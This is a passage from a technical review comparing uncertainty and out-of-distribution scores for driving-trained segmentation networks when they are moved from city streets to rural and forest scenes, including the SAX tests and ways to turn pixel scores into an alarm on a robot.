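| Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| Evidential, squared-error loss | 25.7 | 1.6 | 33.4 |
| Evidential, combined Wasserstein and squared-error loss | 53.2 | 20.2 | 50.5 |
| PixOOD | 85.1 | 88.9 | 68.9 |

The ensemble did barely better than guessing, despite its good results on MUAD. Participants in the benchmark can choose their own networks, so the table compares complete systems and doesn't isolate the effect of each score. Still, running several networks clearly does not guarantee good detection.

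The Mahalanobis results are the most relevant to a forest robot. The method clearly beat maximum softmax on LostAndFound, which closely resembles Cityscapes, but did worse than maximum softmax on RoadAnomaly21. Chan and colleagues say that methods that rely on Cityscapes statistics typically get worse when the setting changes, and link the poor results on RoadObstacle21 to its varied road surfaces. Another feature-based method, which estimates how common a pixel's features were in training, fell from 61.7% on LostAndFound to 0.8% on RoadObstacle21.

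The evidential results depend heavily on the squared-error weight in the loss. On RoadObstacle21, average precision was 30.7% with a weight of 0.40, 20.2% with 0.45 and 12.2% with 0.50. Brosch and colleagues chose 0.45 because it did best on LostAndFound, one of the test sets, so the advantage over plain entropy on LostAndFound may be smaller on new images.

Shoeb and colleagues compared two of the simpler scores, maximum logit and entropy, on a network with a DINOv2 backbone and 83% mIoU on Cityscapes. Maximum logit had a higher average precision on LostAndFound (60.2% against 36.9%), but both had 42.7% on RoadObstacle21. Standardizing the logits also has mixed effects. In the results Zhao and colleagues collected, standardized logits had a lower FPR95 than maximum softmax on RoadAnomaly21 (39.5% against 72.0%) but a higher one on RoadObstacle21 (36.8% against 16.6%).

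A larger gain came from outlier exposure, which trains the network on images of objects outside the class list. When Shoeb and colleagues trained their network to give high entropy on such objects, average precision on LostAndFound rose from 36.9% to 85.4%, while mIoU on familiar classes fell by about two points. The added images showed everyday objects, so the result doesn't show whether the method helps with unfamiliar ground.

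The newest detectors score higher still. Mu and colleagues report an average precision of 96.6% for LARAD on RoadAnomaly21 and 90.6% on RoadObstacle21. They argue that earlier detectors mostly respond to unfamiliar texture and can miss a traffic cone in the middle of a lane, because cones are common at the roadside. They therefore train LARAD on more than 6,000 images in which ordinary street objects appear on the road.

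### Why a high rank may not carry over to a forest

Most benchmark images show an unknown object against a familiar background, but on a trail the background is unfamiliar too. Suppose a detector gives asphalt a score of 0.1 and a box on it 0.8, so that a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If leaf litter in the forest scores 0.7 and a fallen log 0.8, the same threshold flags the entire trail. Raising it to 0.75 would separate the log from the litter, but the robot's builder can't know that without labelled forest images.

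Zhao and colleagues describe this problem when scenes change from urban to rural: detectors may give high scores to objects from known classes. The benchmarks partly avoid the problem by design. In RoadAnomaly21, Chan and colleagues excluded regions from scoring when a strong shift from Cityscapes made their status ambiguous. They also excluded 85 night and extreme-weather images from their main RoadObstacle21 experiments because the shift was too large.

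Restricting the score to the road can hide false alarms elsewhere. When de Martino and colleagues tested their version of PixOOD on LostAndFound, average precision was 87.46% on the road region and 0.20% on the full frame. About 0.12% of all pixels are obstacles, so the full-frame result was close to what guessing would give. FPR95 rose from 1.81% to 70.49%. They attribute the whole decline in performance to false positives away from the road.

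This collapse may not apply to every version of the method. Mu and colleagues list PixOOD with an average precision of 93.55% on the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, which also scores much of the roadside. However, Fishyscapes leaves out things that belong to no Cityscapes class, whereas the full-frame test counts everything except the labelled obstacles as familiar. De Martino and colleagues also used a smaller backbone than the original PixOOD. Their result is still a good reason to test a detector on complete frames, because a forest robot has no road mask.

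LARAD can miss anomalies that the segmentation model labels with high confidence. It starts from a map of one minus the confidence, and its anomaly search can only attend to patches where this value exceeds 0.1. If the segmentation model labels a muddy ditch as road with a confidence of 0.95, the search skips the ditch. LARAD also relies on learned patterns of where objects belong on a street, which are of little use on a trail with no lanes or kerbs.

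The benchmarks also test how well a method detects unknown objects, not how well it detects misclassifications. A detector could rank first at finding stuffed toys on asphalt and still miss leaf litter that the model has labelled as road. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment".

The ranking of uncertainty scores may reverse from one kind of image to another. *SABRE* (2026) compared detectors on everyday photographs and on images of human tissue. Confidence-based scores worked well on the photographs but did worse than chance on the tissue images, where Mahalanobis distance remained reliable. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's web images, however, Mahalanobis distance did worse than maximum softmax. Anyone choosing a score for a forest robot therefore needs a comparison on forest images.

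## How the scores perform from city streets to the New Forest and Scotland

The closest published comparison of uncertainty scores on forest images is the SAX test by Williams and colleagues. They ran driving-trained networks on images from London, the New Forest and the Scottish Highlands, and measured how well each score identified the pixels the networks had mislabelled. When all the labelled training images came from Cityscapes, every standard score did poorly in Scotland. Training on more varied driving images improved most results and changed which score was best.

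### The SAX images

SAX stands for Sense-Assess-eXplain, a project that recorded driving in unusual and difficult places. *Learning Distributional Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation* (Williams, 2024), the doctoral thesis behind the test, describes the three sites. The London images range from dry and overcast to dark with light rain. The New Forest images show small towns and the country around them, where road edges are less clear and horses, cows and donkeys roam freely. The Scottish images come from in and around the Ardverikie Estate, often far from public roads, where heather moorland replaces the grass patches that Cityscapes labels as terrain.

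The annotators followed the Cityscapes labelling rules and deliberately chose some images with objects that fit none of the classes. The roughly 700 labelled images are only for testing. Each site also has about 100,000 unlabelled images, sampled from video four times a second. Williams removed those taken too close to a test image in time or place, but did not otherwise sort them.

It is unclear how the test treats unpaved tracks. The thesis says that the road class in Scotland often consists of dirt and gravel tracks, but Williams and colleagues count gravel roads as undefined. If every label on these tracks is scored as an error, that may explain some of the low accuracy in Scotland.

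The main network was DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet18 backbone. The team chose ResNet18, the smallest common ResNet, because a robot needs fast results. After training only on Cityscapes, the network labelled 57.1% of pixels correctly in London, 53.8% in the New Forest and 39.4% in Scotland.

### Standard scores on a Cityscapes network

The table gives each score's AUROC for misclassification detection.

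| Score | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 |
| Dropout, entropy | 0.727 | 0.739 | 0.735 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.725 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.551 | 0.612 | 0.532 |
| Feature distance (Mahalanobis) | 0.620 | 0.605 | 0.607 |

The thesis reports an AUROC of 0.824 for softmax on Cityscapes, so much of the drop in AUROC had already occurred in London, which has paved streets and familiar classes.

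The ensemble did worse than a single network's softmax score at all three sites, and going from five members to ten lowered its entropy result further. On KITTI, however, the five-member ensemble reached 0.845 with entropy, compared with 0.785 for softmax, so its members were not simply bad networks. They probably made the same mistakes in the Highlands, because mutual information, which measures how much they disagree, did little better than guessing there.

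Dropout was the best of the standard methods, but the comparison may favour it slightly. Williams and colleagues tried several dropout rates and numbers of runs and reported the best combination, a rate of 0.2 with eight runs. The dropout network also labelled more pixels correctly than the ordinary one, so some of its advantage may come from a better network rather than from the score.

### What the softmax score leaves for a planner

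To act on a score, a robot needs a threshold. A pixel counts as certain if its uncertainty is below the threshold and uncertain if it is above. Williams and colleagues measure detection accuracy, the share of all pixels that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. They also report p(a,c), the share that are accurate and certain, which measures how much correct information the planner can use.

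For softmax in Scotland, the highest detection accuracy at any threshold was 65.7%, with a p(a,c) of 16.4%. Since the network labelled 39.4% of pixels correctly, the rest of the table follows:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 16.4% | 23.0% |
| Wrong label | 11.3% | 49.3% |

A planner that ignores uncertain pixels would lose about 72% of the image, including more than half of the correctly labelled pixels. About four in ten of the remaining pixels would still be mislabelled. These figures are for the whole image, including sky and distant hillsides, so they could be better or worse for the ground ahead.

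Flagging every pixel as uncertain would give a detection accuracy of 60.6%, because that is the share of wrong labels. The best softmax threshold improves on this by only five percentage points.

A useless model can therefore have a high detection accuracy. In one of the team's failed experiments, a network had a detection accuracy of 90.2% in Scotland, but it labelled at most a tenth of the pixels correctly and was certain of none of those, so its p(a,c) was zero.

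AUROC can hide the same problem because it does not depend on how many labels are correct. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes a test with strong artificial noise and blur. The Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 0.764 to 0.186, but the AUROC for finding errors fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. By then most pixels were mislabelled, and the uncertainty score could not efficiently separate out the few correct ones.

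### Giving confident errors more weight

Detection accuracy counts a confident error and a needless warning equally. Williams and colleagues argue that confident errors are worse for a robot, because they can cause accidents, whereas needless warnings mostly make it slow. They therefore also use the F0.5 score:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,TP}{1.25\,TP + FP + 0.25\,FN}$$

Here TP counts correct pixels marked certain, FP counts wrong pixels marked certain, and FN counts correct pixels marked uncertain. The denominator weights FP four times as heavily as FN.

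Suppose a network labels 600 of 1,000 pixels correctly. A loose threshold marks 500 correct and 150 wrong pixels as certain, while a strict one marks 350 correct and 30 wrong. Switching from the loose threshold to the strict one raises F0.5 from 0.78 to 0.83, but lowers detection accuracy from 75% to 72% and p(a,c), the share of all pixels that are both correct and marked certain, from 50% to 35%.

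The appropriate measure depends on the use. Williams and colleagues consider detection accuracy reasonable when a robot builds a map from many views of the same place, because later views can correct an error. F0.5 makes more sense for steering, although a needless warning can end the run on a narrow trail with no way round.

F0.5 also depends on the share of pixels the network labels correctly. For the Cityscapes network, that share is 0.538 in the New Forest and 0.394 in Scotland, so marking every pixel certain would give F0.5 scores of 0.59 and 0.45. The softmax scores of 0.687 and 0.555 are only about 0.1 higher. The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the share of correct pixels, since guessing gives an area equal to that share, although Williams and colleagues describe the measure as insensitive to it.

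### How γ-SSL learns from unlabelled images

The method that Williams and colleagues propose, γ-SSL, trains the network to separate pixels it can label from pixels it can't. It uses labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled images from the place where the robot will work. Training repeats these steps:

1. The network turns each position in a batch of labelled city images into a list of 256 features, scaled to length 1. The average for each class, scaled to length 1 again, is that class's prototype $\pi_k$.
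2. For a pixel with features $z$, the similarity to class $k$ is $s_k = z^\top \pi_k$. The pixel gets the label of the most similar prototype. It is certain if that similarity exceeds a threshold $\gamma$.
3. The system makes two altered copies of an unlabelled image. One is an enlarged crop of part of the other, and their colours differ. The network segments both, and the software lines up the matching pixels. A pixel is consistent if it gets the same label in both copies.
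4. The system sets $\gamma$ so that the share of certain pixels equals the share of consistent ones. If 70% of pixels are consistent, the 70% with the highest similarities become certain.
5. The network's weights change to make the two copies agree more closely, but only at certain pixels.

The loss in the last step is

$$L_c = \frac{\sum_i M_i\,H(p'_i,\,p_i)}{\sum_i M_i}$$

where $M_i$ is 1 for a certain pixel and 0 otherwise. The cross-entropy $H$ measures how badly the class probabilities $p_i$ from one copy match the probabilities $p'_i$ from the other. Lowering this loss pulls certain pixels towards their nearest prototype. Uncertain pixels get no such pull, so the gap between the two groups grows. Ordinary training on the Cityscapes labels continues throughout.

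The method assumes that a label is probably right if it stays the same when the image is cropped and recoloured. This could fail on a trail, because if the network labels leaf litter as road in both copies, training will make it more certain of the mistake. Williams warns that such errors are hard to undo once they begin to spread, but suggests that the method mostly avoids them because few pixels are consistent at the start, so it trains only on the most certain ones.

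The network could also achieve perfect consistency by giving every pixel the same label. To prevent this, two extra losses spread the features and the prototypes apart. The two copies also go through different final stages, one using the prototypes and the other an ordinary output layer. When the team used the same final stage for both copies, training nearly always collapsed, typically with most pixels labelled road. One of these collapsed networks still had an AUROC of 0.851 in London, not far below the full method's 0.895.

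### Going to Scotland by way of London

Training directly on Scottish images helped less than training on New Forest ones. Williams and colleagues therefore added an intermediate stage, training the network on unlabelled London images before training it on images from the final site. In the table, p(a,c) is the value at the threshold with the highest detection accuracy.

| Method | AUROC, New Forest | AUROC, Scotland | p(a,c), New Forest | p(a,c), Scotland |
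|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.686 | 0.674 | 39.6% | 16.4% |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.774 | 0.725 | 62.5% | 23.4% |
| γ-SSL, direct | 0.880 | 0.776 | 48.3% | 26.0% |
| γ-SSL, London first | 0.880 | 0.859 | 60.8% | 43.1% |

In the New Forest, the London stage left AUROC unchanged but gave the planner a quarter more pixels that were both correct and certain. In Scotland it improved both measures, probably because a network trained only on Cityscapes produces too few consistent labels in the Highlands to learn much from them, while London is similar enough to Cityscapes for learning to begin. But the London stage also adds about 100,000 images, so the gains may come from the order of training, the extra data, or both.

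The gain is large enough to be useful for planning. In Scotland, at the threshold with the best F0.5, 37.0% of pixels were both correct and certain with the London stage, compared with 20.5% for softmax. The published figures also imply that more than 80% of the certain pixels were correct with the London stage, compared with about 56% for softmax.

γ-SSL changes the labels as well as the uncertainty score. In London, for example, it raised the share of correct labels from 57.1% to 70.3%. Its AUROC therefore describes a different set of errors from the softmax one, and some of the improvement may come from errors that are easier to find.

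### What helps without images from the site

Williams and colleagues also tested a version of the method for builders who have no recordings from the trail. It trains on Cityscapes labels alone and uses similarity to the prototypes as the score. Its AUROC was 0.774 in the New Forest and 0.720 in Scotland. This version performs nearly as well as dropout with mutual information and needs only one run per frame.

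Mahalanobis distance also compares features with class averages but reached only about 0.6 on the same network, so small choices in how to measure distance can evidently make a large difference.

The rest of the gain came from the unlabelled images. When the team ran the consistency training on Cityscapes images, AUROC stayed at 0.771 in the New Forest and fell to 0.669 in Scotland. Restricting the training to certain pixels also mattered. When the team used images from the right site but applied the loss to all pixels, AUROC was 0.761 in the New Forest and 0.711 in Scotland.

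Training on unrelated everyday images can also improve error detection on rural scenes. In an earlier experiment in the thesis, Williams used a form of outlier exposure, blending images from a large general collection into city scenes. This raised the AUROC of softmax from 0.686 to 0.765 in the New Forest and from 0.674 to 0.760 in Scotland. The improvement depended on the blending method. With CutMix's plain rectangles, the AUROC in Scotland was 0.641, lower than without outlier exposure.

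### Speed

Williams and colleagues timed the methods on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics card, and on the processor of a MacBook Pro.

| Method | Frames per second, V100 | Frames per second, laptop processor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 159 | 1.5 |
| γ-SSL | 183 | 1.5 |
| Dropout, eight runs | 20 | 0.5 |
| Ensemble of five, all in memory | 27 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble of five, loaded one at a time | 5 | 0.75 |

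γ-SSL adds no delay because all the extra work happens in training. Few mobile robots carry a V100, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute speeds. If a robot's computer runs the ordinary network at 15 frames per second, the same ratios would give about two for dropout and two or three for the faster ensemble.

### Do the threshold and the training carry over?

Finding the best threshold normally takes labelled images from the site. The team compared the value of $\gamma$ produced by training with thresholds chosen on 1, 5 or 20 labelled images, drawing the images at random 100 times. Thresholds chosen on very few images gave erratic results. The value from training needed no labels and did almost as well as a threshold chosen on 20 images.

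A threshold chosen at one site also worked well at the others. For the model trained on London images, the best London threshold gave an F0.5 of 0.7839 in Scotland, compared with 0.7853 for the best possible Scottish threshold. The losses for the other pairs of sites were even smaller. This is encouraging for a robot that travels between landscapes, but all three sites belong to one recording project. The result also applies only to γ-SSL, which trains its features to fit a single threshold, so a softmax threshold may not transfer as well.

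Changing the site still lowered the score, because of the model rather than the threshold. In Scotland, the model trained on Scottish images reached an F0.5 of 0.826, about four points higher than the model trained on London images.

WildDash was a harder test because γ-SSL had trained on none of its images. The version trained on London images and then Scottish ones had an AUROC of 0.852, so it had learned more than the appearance of one estate. The best standard method was the five-member ensemble with entropy, at 0.803, although the same kind of ensemble had been among the weaker methods at the three SAX sites.

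### Training on BDD instead of Cityscapes

The team then repeated the test with labelled images from Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD), a US driving dataset recorded by day and night and in rain, snow and fog. BDD uses the same classes as Cityscapes but has more than twice as many labelled training images, about 7,000. The table gives AUROC for each training set.

| Score | New Forest, Cityscapes | New Forest, BDD | Scotland, Cityscapes | Scotland, BDD |
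|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.686 | 0.819 | 0.674 | 0.810 |
| Dropout, entropy | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.735 | 0.822 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.774 | 0.816 | 0.725 | 0.739 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.645 | 0.854 | 0.629 | 0.862 |
| Feature distance | 0.605 | 0.599 | 0.607 | 0.563 |
| γ-SSL, London first | 0.880 | 0.882 | 0.859 | 0.855 |

The new training images alone improved softmax by more than 13 points at each site. With Cityscapes, switching from softmax to the best dropout score gained at most nine points. A builder who can choose between published driving models should therefore check how varied each model's training images are before implementing a more complicated score.

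The ranking of the scores also changed. Ensemble entropy did much worse than softmax on city streets but better at both rural sites, and in Scotland it slightly outperformed γ-SSL. Mutual information was the better dropout score in the New Forest after training on Cityscapes, but entropy was better after training on BDD. Only feature distance stayed near the bottom. A score that ranks first on one driving-trained model may do badly on another, so the scores need to be compared on the model the robot will use.

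γ-SSL barely changed, perhaps because the unlabelled images had already supplied much of the variety that Cityscapes lacks. It also kept one advantage over the ensemble in Scotland. At the thresholds with the highest detection accuracy, 41.7% of pixels were correct and certain with γ-SSL, compared with 34.7% for the ensemble of five.

BDD is both larger and more varied than Cityscapes, so the test can't separate the effect of size from that of variety. Training on BDD also wasn't better at every site. In London, γ-SSL labelled slightly more pixels correctly when trained on Cityscapes (70.3%) than on BDD (68.8%).

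### The same test with DINOv2

ResNet18 was already an old design in 2024. A follow-up paper, *Masked γ-SSL* (Williams, Gadd and colleagues, 2024), repeated the test with a small DINOv2 backbone and a Mask2Former decoder, again with Cityscapes labels. It also simplified the consistency step, which now hides half of the image patches at random and compares the resulting labels with those from a frozen network given the whole image. Because one network is frozen, the two can't collapse together.

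The table gives the best F0.5 in each place and the p(a,c) at that threshold. The first two rows repeat the ResNet18 results.

| Network and method | F0.5, New Forest | p(a,c) | F0.5, Scotland | p(a,c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, softmax | 0.687 | 37.0% | 0.555 | 20.5% |
| ResNet18, γ-SSL, London first | 0.885 | 53.2% | 0.826 | 37.0% |
| DINOv2, softmax | 0.883 | 65.9% | 0.805 | 45.8% |
| DINOv2 with frozen backbone, softmax | 0.916 | 64.1% | 0.857 | 50.7% |
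| DINOv2, dropout, five runs | 0.912 | 64.0% | 0.803 | 41.6% |
| DINOv2, Mahalanobis distance | 0.881 | 68.3% | 0.778 | 41.5% |
| DINOv2, ensemble of five | 0.940 | 69.7% | 0.894 | 55.2% |
| DINOv2, masked γ-SSL | 0.948 | 69.6% | 0.905 | 56.8% |

With a frozen DINOv2 backbone, plain softmax did better at both sites than γ-SSL did with ResNet18, without using any images from those sites. Part of this improvement comes from more accurate labels, which raise F0.5 on their own. The decoder also changed, so the improvement may not be due entirely to DINOv2. But p(a,c), which matters to a planner, rose from 20.5% to 50.7% in Scotland with the same softmax score.

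When the backbone is frozen, only the decoder learns from Cityscapes. Freezing it slightly lowered F0.5 on Cityscapes, from 0.944 to 0.933, but raised it at every other site. Williams and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which fits the features more closely to city streets and makes them less general. A frozen backbone is therefore worth trying when training a segmentation network for off-road use, even if its Cityscapes score is a little lower.

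The ensemble nearly matched masked γ-SSL in Scotland without needing any Scottish images. When masked γ-SSL was trained on London images instead, its F0.5 in Scotland was 0.889, slightly below the ensemble's 0.894. The main argument for masked γ-SSL is therefore speed, since it runs one network per frame and the ensemble runs five.

Masked γ-SSL was also less sensitive to its settings than the older crop-and-recolour training. In the New Forest, two masking rates gave F0.5 scores of 0.945 and 0.951, while two variants of the older training gave 0.926 and 0.891.

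### How far the results apply to a forest robot

The same Oxford group recorded the images, chose and labelled the test set, designed γ-SSL and ran the competing methods. Developers who know the test images well can unintentionally tune a method to them, though this doesn't mean the numbers are wrong. γ-SSL also had the highest AUROC on KITTI and BDD images, which is some evidence that its advantage doesn't depend on such tuning, but its lead was smaller there. On KITTI it reached 0.888, against 0.864 for dropout with entropy.

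No other group appears to have published a replication, with either the original network or a newer one. In the nearest related work, *Lightweight Uncertainty Quantification with Simplex Semantic Segmentation for Terrain Traversability* (2024), the familiar training data are off-road images from RELLIS-3D, and the uncertainty method is tested on images from elsewhere. The paper reports better ROC curves than a standard method on six datasets but does not test the move from city streets to a forest.

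The test set is also small, and the Scottish result mostly applies to one estate and its surroundings. The tables give one figure per method with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two, such as the one between the ensemble and masked γ-SSL, could be due to chance.

The test checks predictions against Cityscapes classes rather than driveability, so it ignores how much an error matters to the robot. The images also came from a vehicle that kept to roads and tracks, so they show little of what a small robot sees on a footpath. To apply the comparison to such a robot, a builder could label a few dozen images from the robot's camera by driveability level and recompute AUROC, F0.5 and p(a,c) on the ground pixels.

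## Turning pixel scores into an alarm

An uncertainty score gives a number for every pixel of every frame, but a robot needs a single decision about whether its perception system is outside its training distribution. An alarm signals that it is. To build an alarm from these scores, a robot builder must choose which pixels to include, how to combine their scores into one number per frame, which recordings define normal, and how high the number must be, and for how long, to trigger it.

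The choice of alarm rule can matter as much as the score itself. In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) applied five alarm rules to the same hazard score on an off-road robot, all with a target of ten false alarms an hour. The best rule caught 85 of 142 hazards and the worst caught 16.

### Which pixels count

Averaging scores over the whole frame works well for recognising an unfamiliar scene, but is less useful for judging the ground just ahead, which may fill only a tenth of the image. Kang and Seo project the planned path into the camera image as a strip as wide as the robot, and average the image features inside it separately from those of the whole frame. Uncertainty scores can be averaged over the same strip.

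A geometric corridor still includes any part of the path that the model mislabels as vegetation. Selecting the path by its label, for example by averaging over all pixels labelled road, would drop those pixels just when they matter. But the corridor requires a planned path and an accurate camera angle, and it leaves out a cyclist approaching from the side. It also can't include ground that the camera doesn't see. Kang and Seo note that their low camera doesn't show a ditch behind a crest until the robot is on it.

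### Pooling the scores

The mean is the usual way to combine pixel scores, but it changes with the make-up of the scene. Suppose the score averages 0.02 on sky, 0.10 on foliage and 0.10 on the path, which fill 40%, 50% and 10% of the frame. The mean is 0.068. If the robot enters denser woodland, where foliage fills 85% of the frame and sky only 5%, the mean rises to 0.096, although the model's uncertainty on each of the three is unchanged. In the original scene, the path's average score would have to rise from 0.10 to 0.38 to raise the mean by the same amount.

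Other pooling rules respond differently to a small uncertain object. In the table, pixels on a log score 0.80 and all others score 0.10. The log covers 4% of the full frame, and 8% after the builder crops out the upper half.

| Pooling rule | No log | Log, full frame | Log, cropped frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 95th percentile | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Share of pixels above 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 8% |
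| Mean of the pixels above 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Highest average in any small patch | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The percentile misses the log until it covers more than 5% of the frame. The last two rules do best here, but a single leaf stuck to the lens would also set them off. The mean of the pixels above a limit can even fall when every pixel becomes more uncertain, as *Better than Average* points out. Suppose the limit is 0.7, and a frame has 20 pixels at 0.90 and 80 at 0.65. The rule gives 0.90. If every score rises by 0.1, all 100 pixels pass the limit and the result drops to 0.80. The share of pixels above the limit doesn't have this problem, since it rises from 20% to 100%.

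*Better than Average* compared such rules on ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets, mostly from medicine and biology. The mean performed close to chance on six pairs. The best rules averaged the score within each predicted class first, or combined several pooled values and measured how unusual the combination was. In the only driving pair, the model was trained on video-game streets and tested on Cityscapes. The mean did well there because uncertainty rose across much of the image. Moving from city to forest may have the same effect.

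The mean pixel score ranked last overall for finding badly segmented images, partly because of what the paper calls silent failures, images that the model segments badly but with high confidence. A sensible starting point for a forest robot is therefore to track two numbers, the mean over the whole frame to assess the scene and the share of uncertain pixels in the corridor to assess the ground ahead.

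### Choosing the reference recordings

The threshold depends on what the builder counts as normal. If the reference data is Cityscapes, the alarm may stay on for the whole forest run. This is correct, since the forest is outside the training distribution, but the alarm gives no new information after the first minute. Trail runs are a more useful reference if the builder has labelled some of the frames and found the errors acceptable. The alarm then means that the current scene is unlike the places where someone has checked the model. Any confident errors in those runs become part of what counts as normal, so the builder has to check the runs before using them to set the threshold.

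Kang and Seo set their thresholds from the first two minutes of normal driving at each site, aiming for at most ten false alarms an hour. That rate works out to a third of an alarm in two minutes, so in practice the threshold had to be high enough to give none in that time. The thresholds worked fairly well despite the very short sample. Over the full recordings, the best rule gave between 7.3 and 12.9 false alarms an hour at the five test sites. The highest rate comes from only two alarms in nine minutes.

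A local warm-up is risky for an alarm meant to detect unfamiliar scenes. If the robot starts in a forest that the model segments badly, the warm-up makes that forest the baseline. It is safer to compare the whole scene with a fixed reference and use the warm-up only for detecting changes during the run.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

If the builder sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on familiar frames, 5% of familiar frames will exceed it. At 10 frames a second, 30 of the 600 frames each minute will trigger a false alarm. If each frame can trigger an alarm on its own, limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a threshold that only one familiar frame in 36,000 exceeds. A reference set of a few thousand frames is too small to locate that threshold.

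An older approach fits a smooth curve to the normal values and extrapolates to rarer ones. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) applied this to simulated cars, using a network's error in reconstructing the camera image. The recordings were split into windows of about three seconds. With one reconstruction network and one driving model, a threshold set for 5% false alarms flagged 4.2% of normal windows, and one set for 1% flagged 0.3%. At 20 windows a minute, that is about 50 and 4 false alarms an hour. The stricter threshold reduced the share of crashes and road departures predicted in advance from 76% to 55%.

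Another remedy is to require several high frames close together, such as 8 of the last 10. If frames were independent, the chance of at least 8 high ones among 10 would be

$$\sum_{j=8}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,0.05^{\,j}\,0.95^{\,10-j} \approx 1.6\times10^{-9}$$

At 36,000 frames an hour, that is about one false alarm in two years of nonstop driving.

Consecutive video frames are far from independent. A patch of glare that raises the score in one frame will still be there a tenth of a second later. Suppose the same 30 high frames a minute come in two-second bursts of 20. Every burst satisfies the rule, so the robot has 1.5 false alarms a minute, or 90 an hour. The rule still removes single-frame spikes, but it delays the alarm. The eighth high frame comes at least 0.7 seconds after the first, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about a metre in that time.

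### Counting false alarms over whole runs

Because of this dependence, the builder has to measure the false-alarm rate by playing complete familiar runs through the finished alarm. An alarm that stays on for five seconds should count once, not 50 times. Kang and Seo count each build-up to the threshold as one alarm. Stocco and colleagues ignore repeats because the first alarm would already have started a response.

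Suppose six familiar runs of 20 minutes each produce 0, 0, 1, 0, 7 and 0 alarms. That is eight alarms in two hours, or four an hour, but seven come from a single run, perhaps one into the evening sun. Without that run, the rate would be 0.6 an hour. The builder should publish the count for every run, because the average doesn't show how much the runs differ. *MarMot* (2023), which tests alarms for self-driving systems, counts each recording as either one false alarm or none. This avoids treating neighbouring frames as separate evidence, but it scores a run with seven alarms the same as a run with one.

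Runs without any alarm are weaker evidence of a low alarm rate than they seem. If alarms occur at random times, it takes about three hours without one to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one an hour. With the same confidence, 20 alarm-free runs show only that fewer than about 14% of such runs would have an alarm.

### Comparing the full histogram

A pooled score reduces the confidence distribution to one number. A two-sample test instead compares the full distribution in recent frames with the reference. *Failing Loudly* (2018) popularised this approach for the outputs of image classifiers. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

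$$D = \max_x\,\bigl|F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{recent}}(x)\bigr|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of pixels with confidence of at most $x$. If 15% of reference pixels and 40% of recent pixels have confidence of at most 0.9, $D$ is at least 0.25.

The builder should set the threshold for $D$ by comparing each familiar run with all the others and using the resulting values of $D$. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) calibrates a similar test on entropy values this way, with 100 repeated runs on familiar data. The textbook threshold is useless here because it assumes that pixels are independent. With a million pixels on each side, any gap above about 0.002 would count as significant, and two clips from the same trail would differ by more than that.

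Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, measured how many images such tests need. They used a ResNet-50 classifier to compare groups of ordinary photographs with groups of altered or unusual ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the softmax outputs had an AUROC of 0.61 with 10 images, 0.87 with 50 and almost 1 with 1,000. A test on average confidence alone reached only 0.71 with 50 images and 0.88 with 1,000, so the full distribution contains extra information. Because their photographs were unrelated, 50 of them contain much more information than 50 consecutive frames of one trail, so a robot would probably need a longer window.

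A longer window delays the alarm. At 10 frames per second, a 50-frame window covers 5 seconds, in which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 7.5 metres. If the older frames match the reference exactly, $D$ grows in proportion to the share of the window that shows the new terrain. If the threshold is 0.2 and $D$ would be 0.3 with the new terrain filling the window, the alarm goes off when that terrain fills two thirds of the window, after the robot has driven 5 metres.

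### Detecting gradual change with a running sum

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, has no fixed window. In its classical form, which *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies to errors in predicting traffic, each new value adds the logarithm of how much likelier it is after the change than before. This requires knowing what values look like after the change, which a builder can't know for an unfamiliar forest. Kang and Seo therefore use a simpler version. They standardise the score $s_t$ of each frame against normal driving and add up the excess:

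$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \text{med}}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}}, \qquad C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here med is the median score in normal driving and MAD is the median distance from it. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. The alarm goes off when $C_t$ reaches a threshold $h$, and the sum then restarts from zero.

Suppose $k$ is 1, $h$ is 5, and six frames have $z$ values of 0.5, 2.5, 2.0, 0.3, 2.8 and 3.0. The sum goes 0, 1.5, 2.5, 1.8, 3.6 and 5.6, so the alarm goes off at the sixth frame, although none of the scores was extreme. A single spike of 5 would raise the sum from 0 to 4, and it would fall back to 0 over the next normal frames. A slow change that settles at a steady $z$ of 0.8 never raises the sum, however long it lasts, because 0.8 is less than $k$. So $k$ sets how large a lasting change must be for the alarm to detect it.

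On Kang and Seo's robot, CUSUM produced the 85 detections mentioned above, compared with 53 for a threshold on single frames and 26 for a sum over the last eight frames. The score rose weakly but steadily as the robot approached a hazard, which suits CUSUM. However, their score is not an uncertainty score, because it comes from a network trained to predict when a person would judge it unsafe to continue. CUSUM may work less well with softmax confidence.

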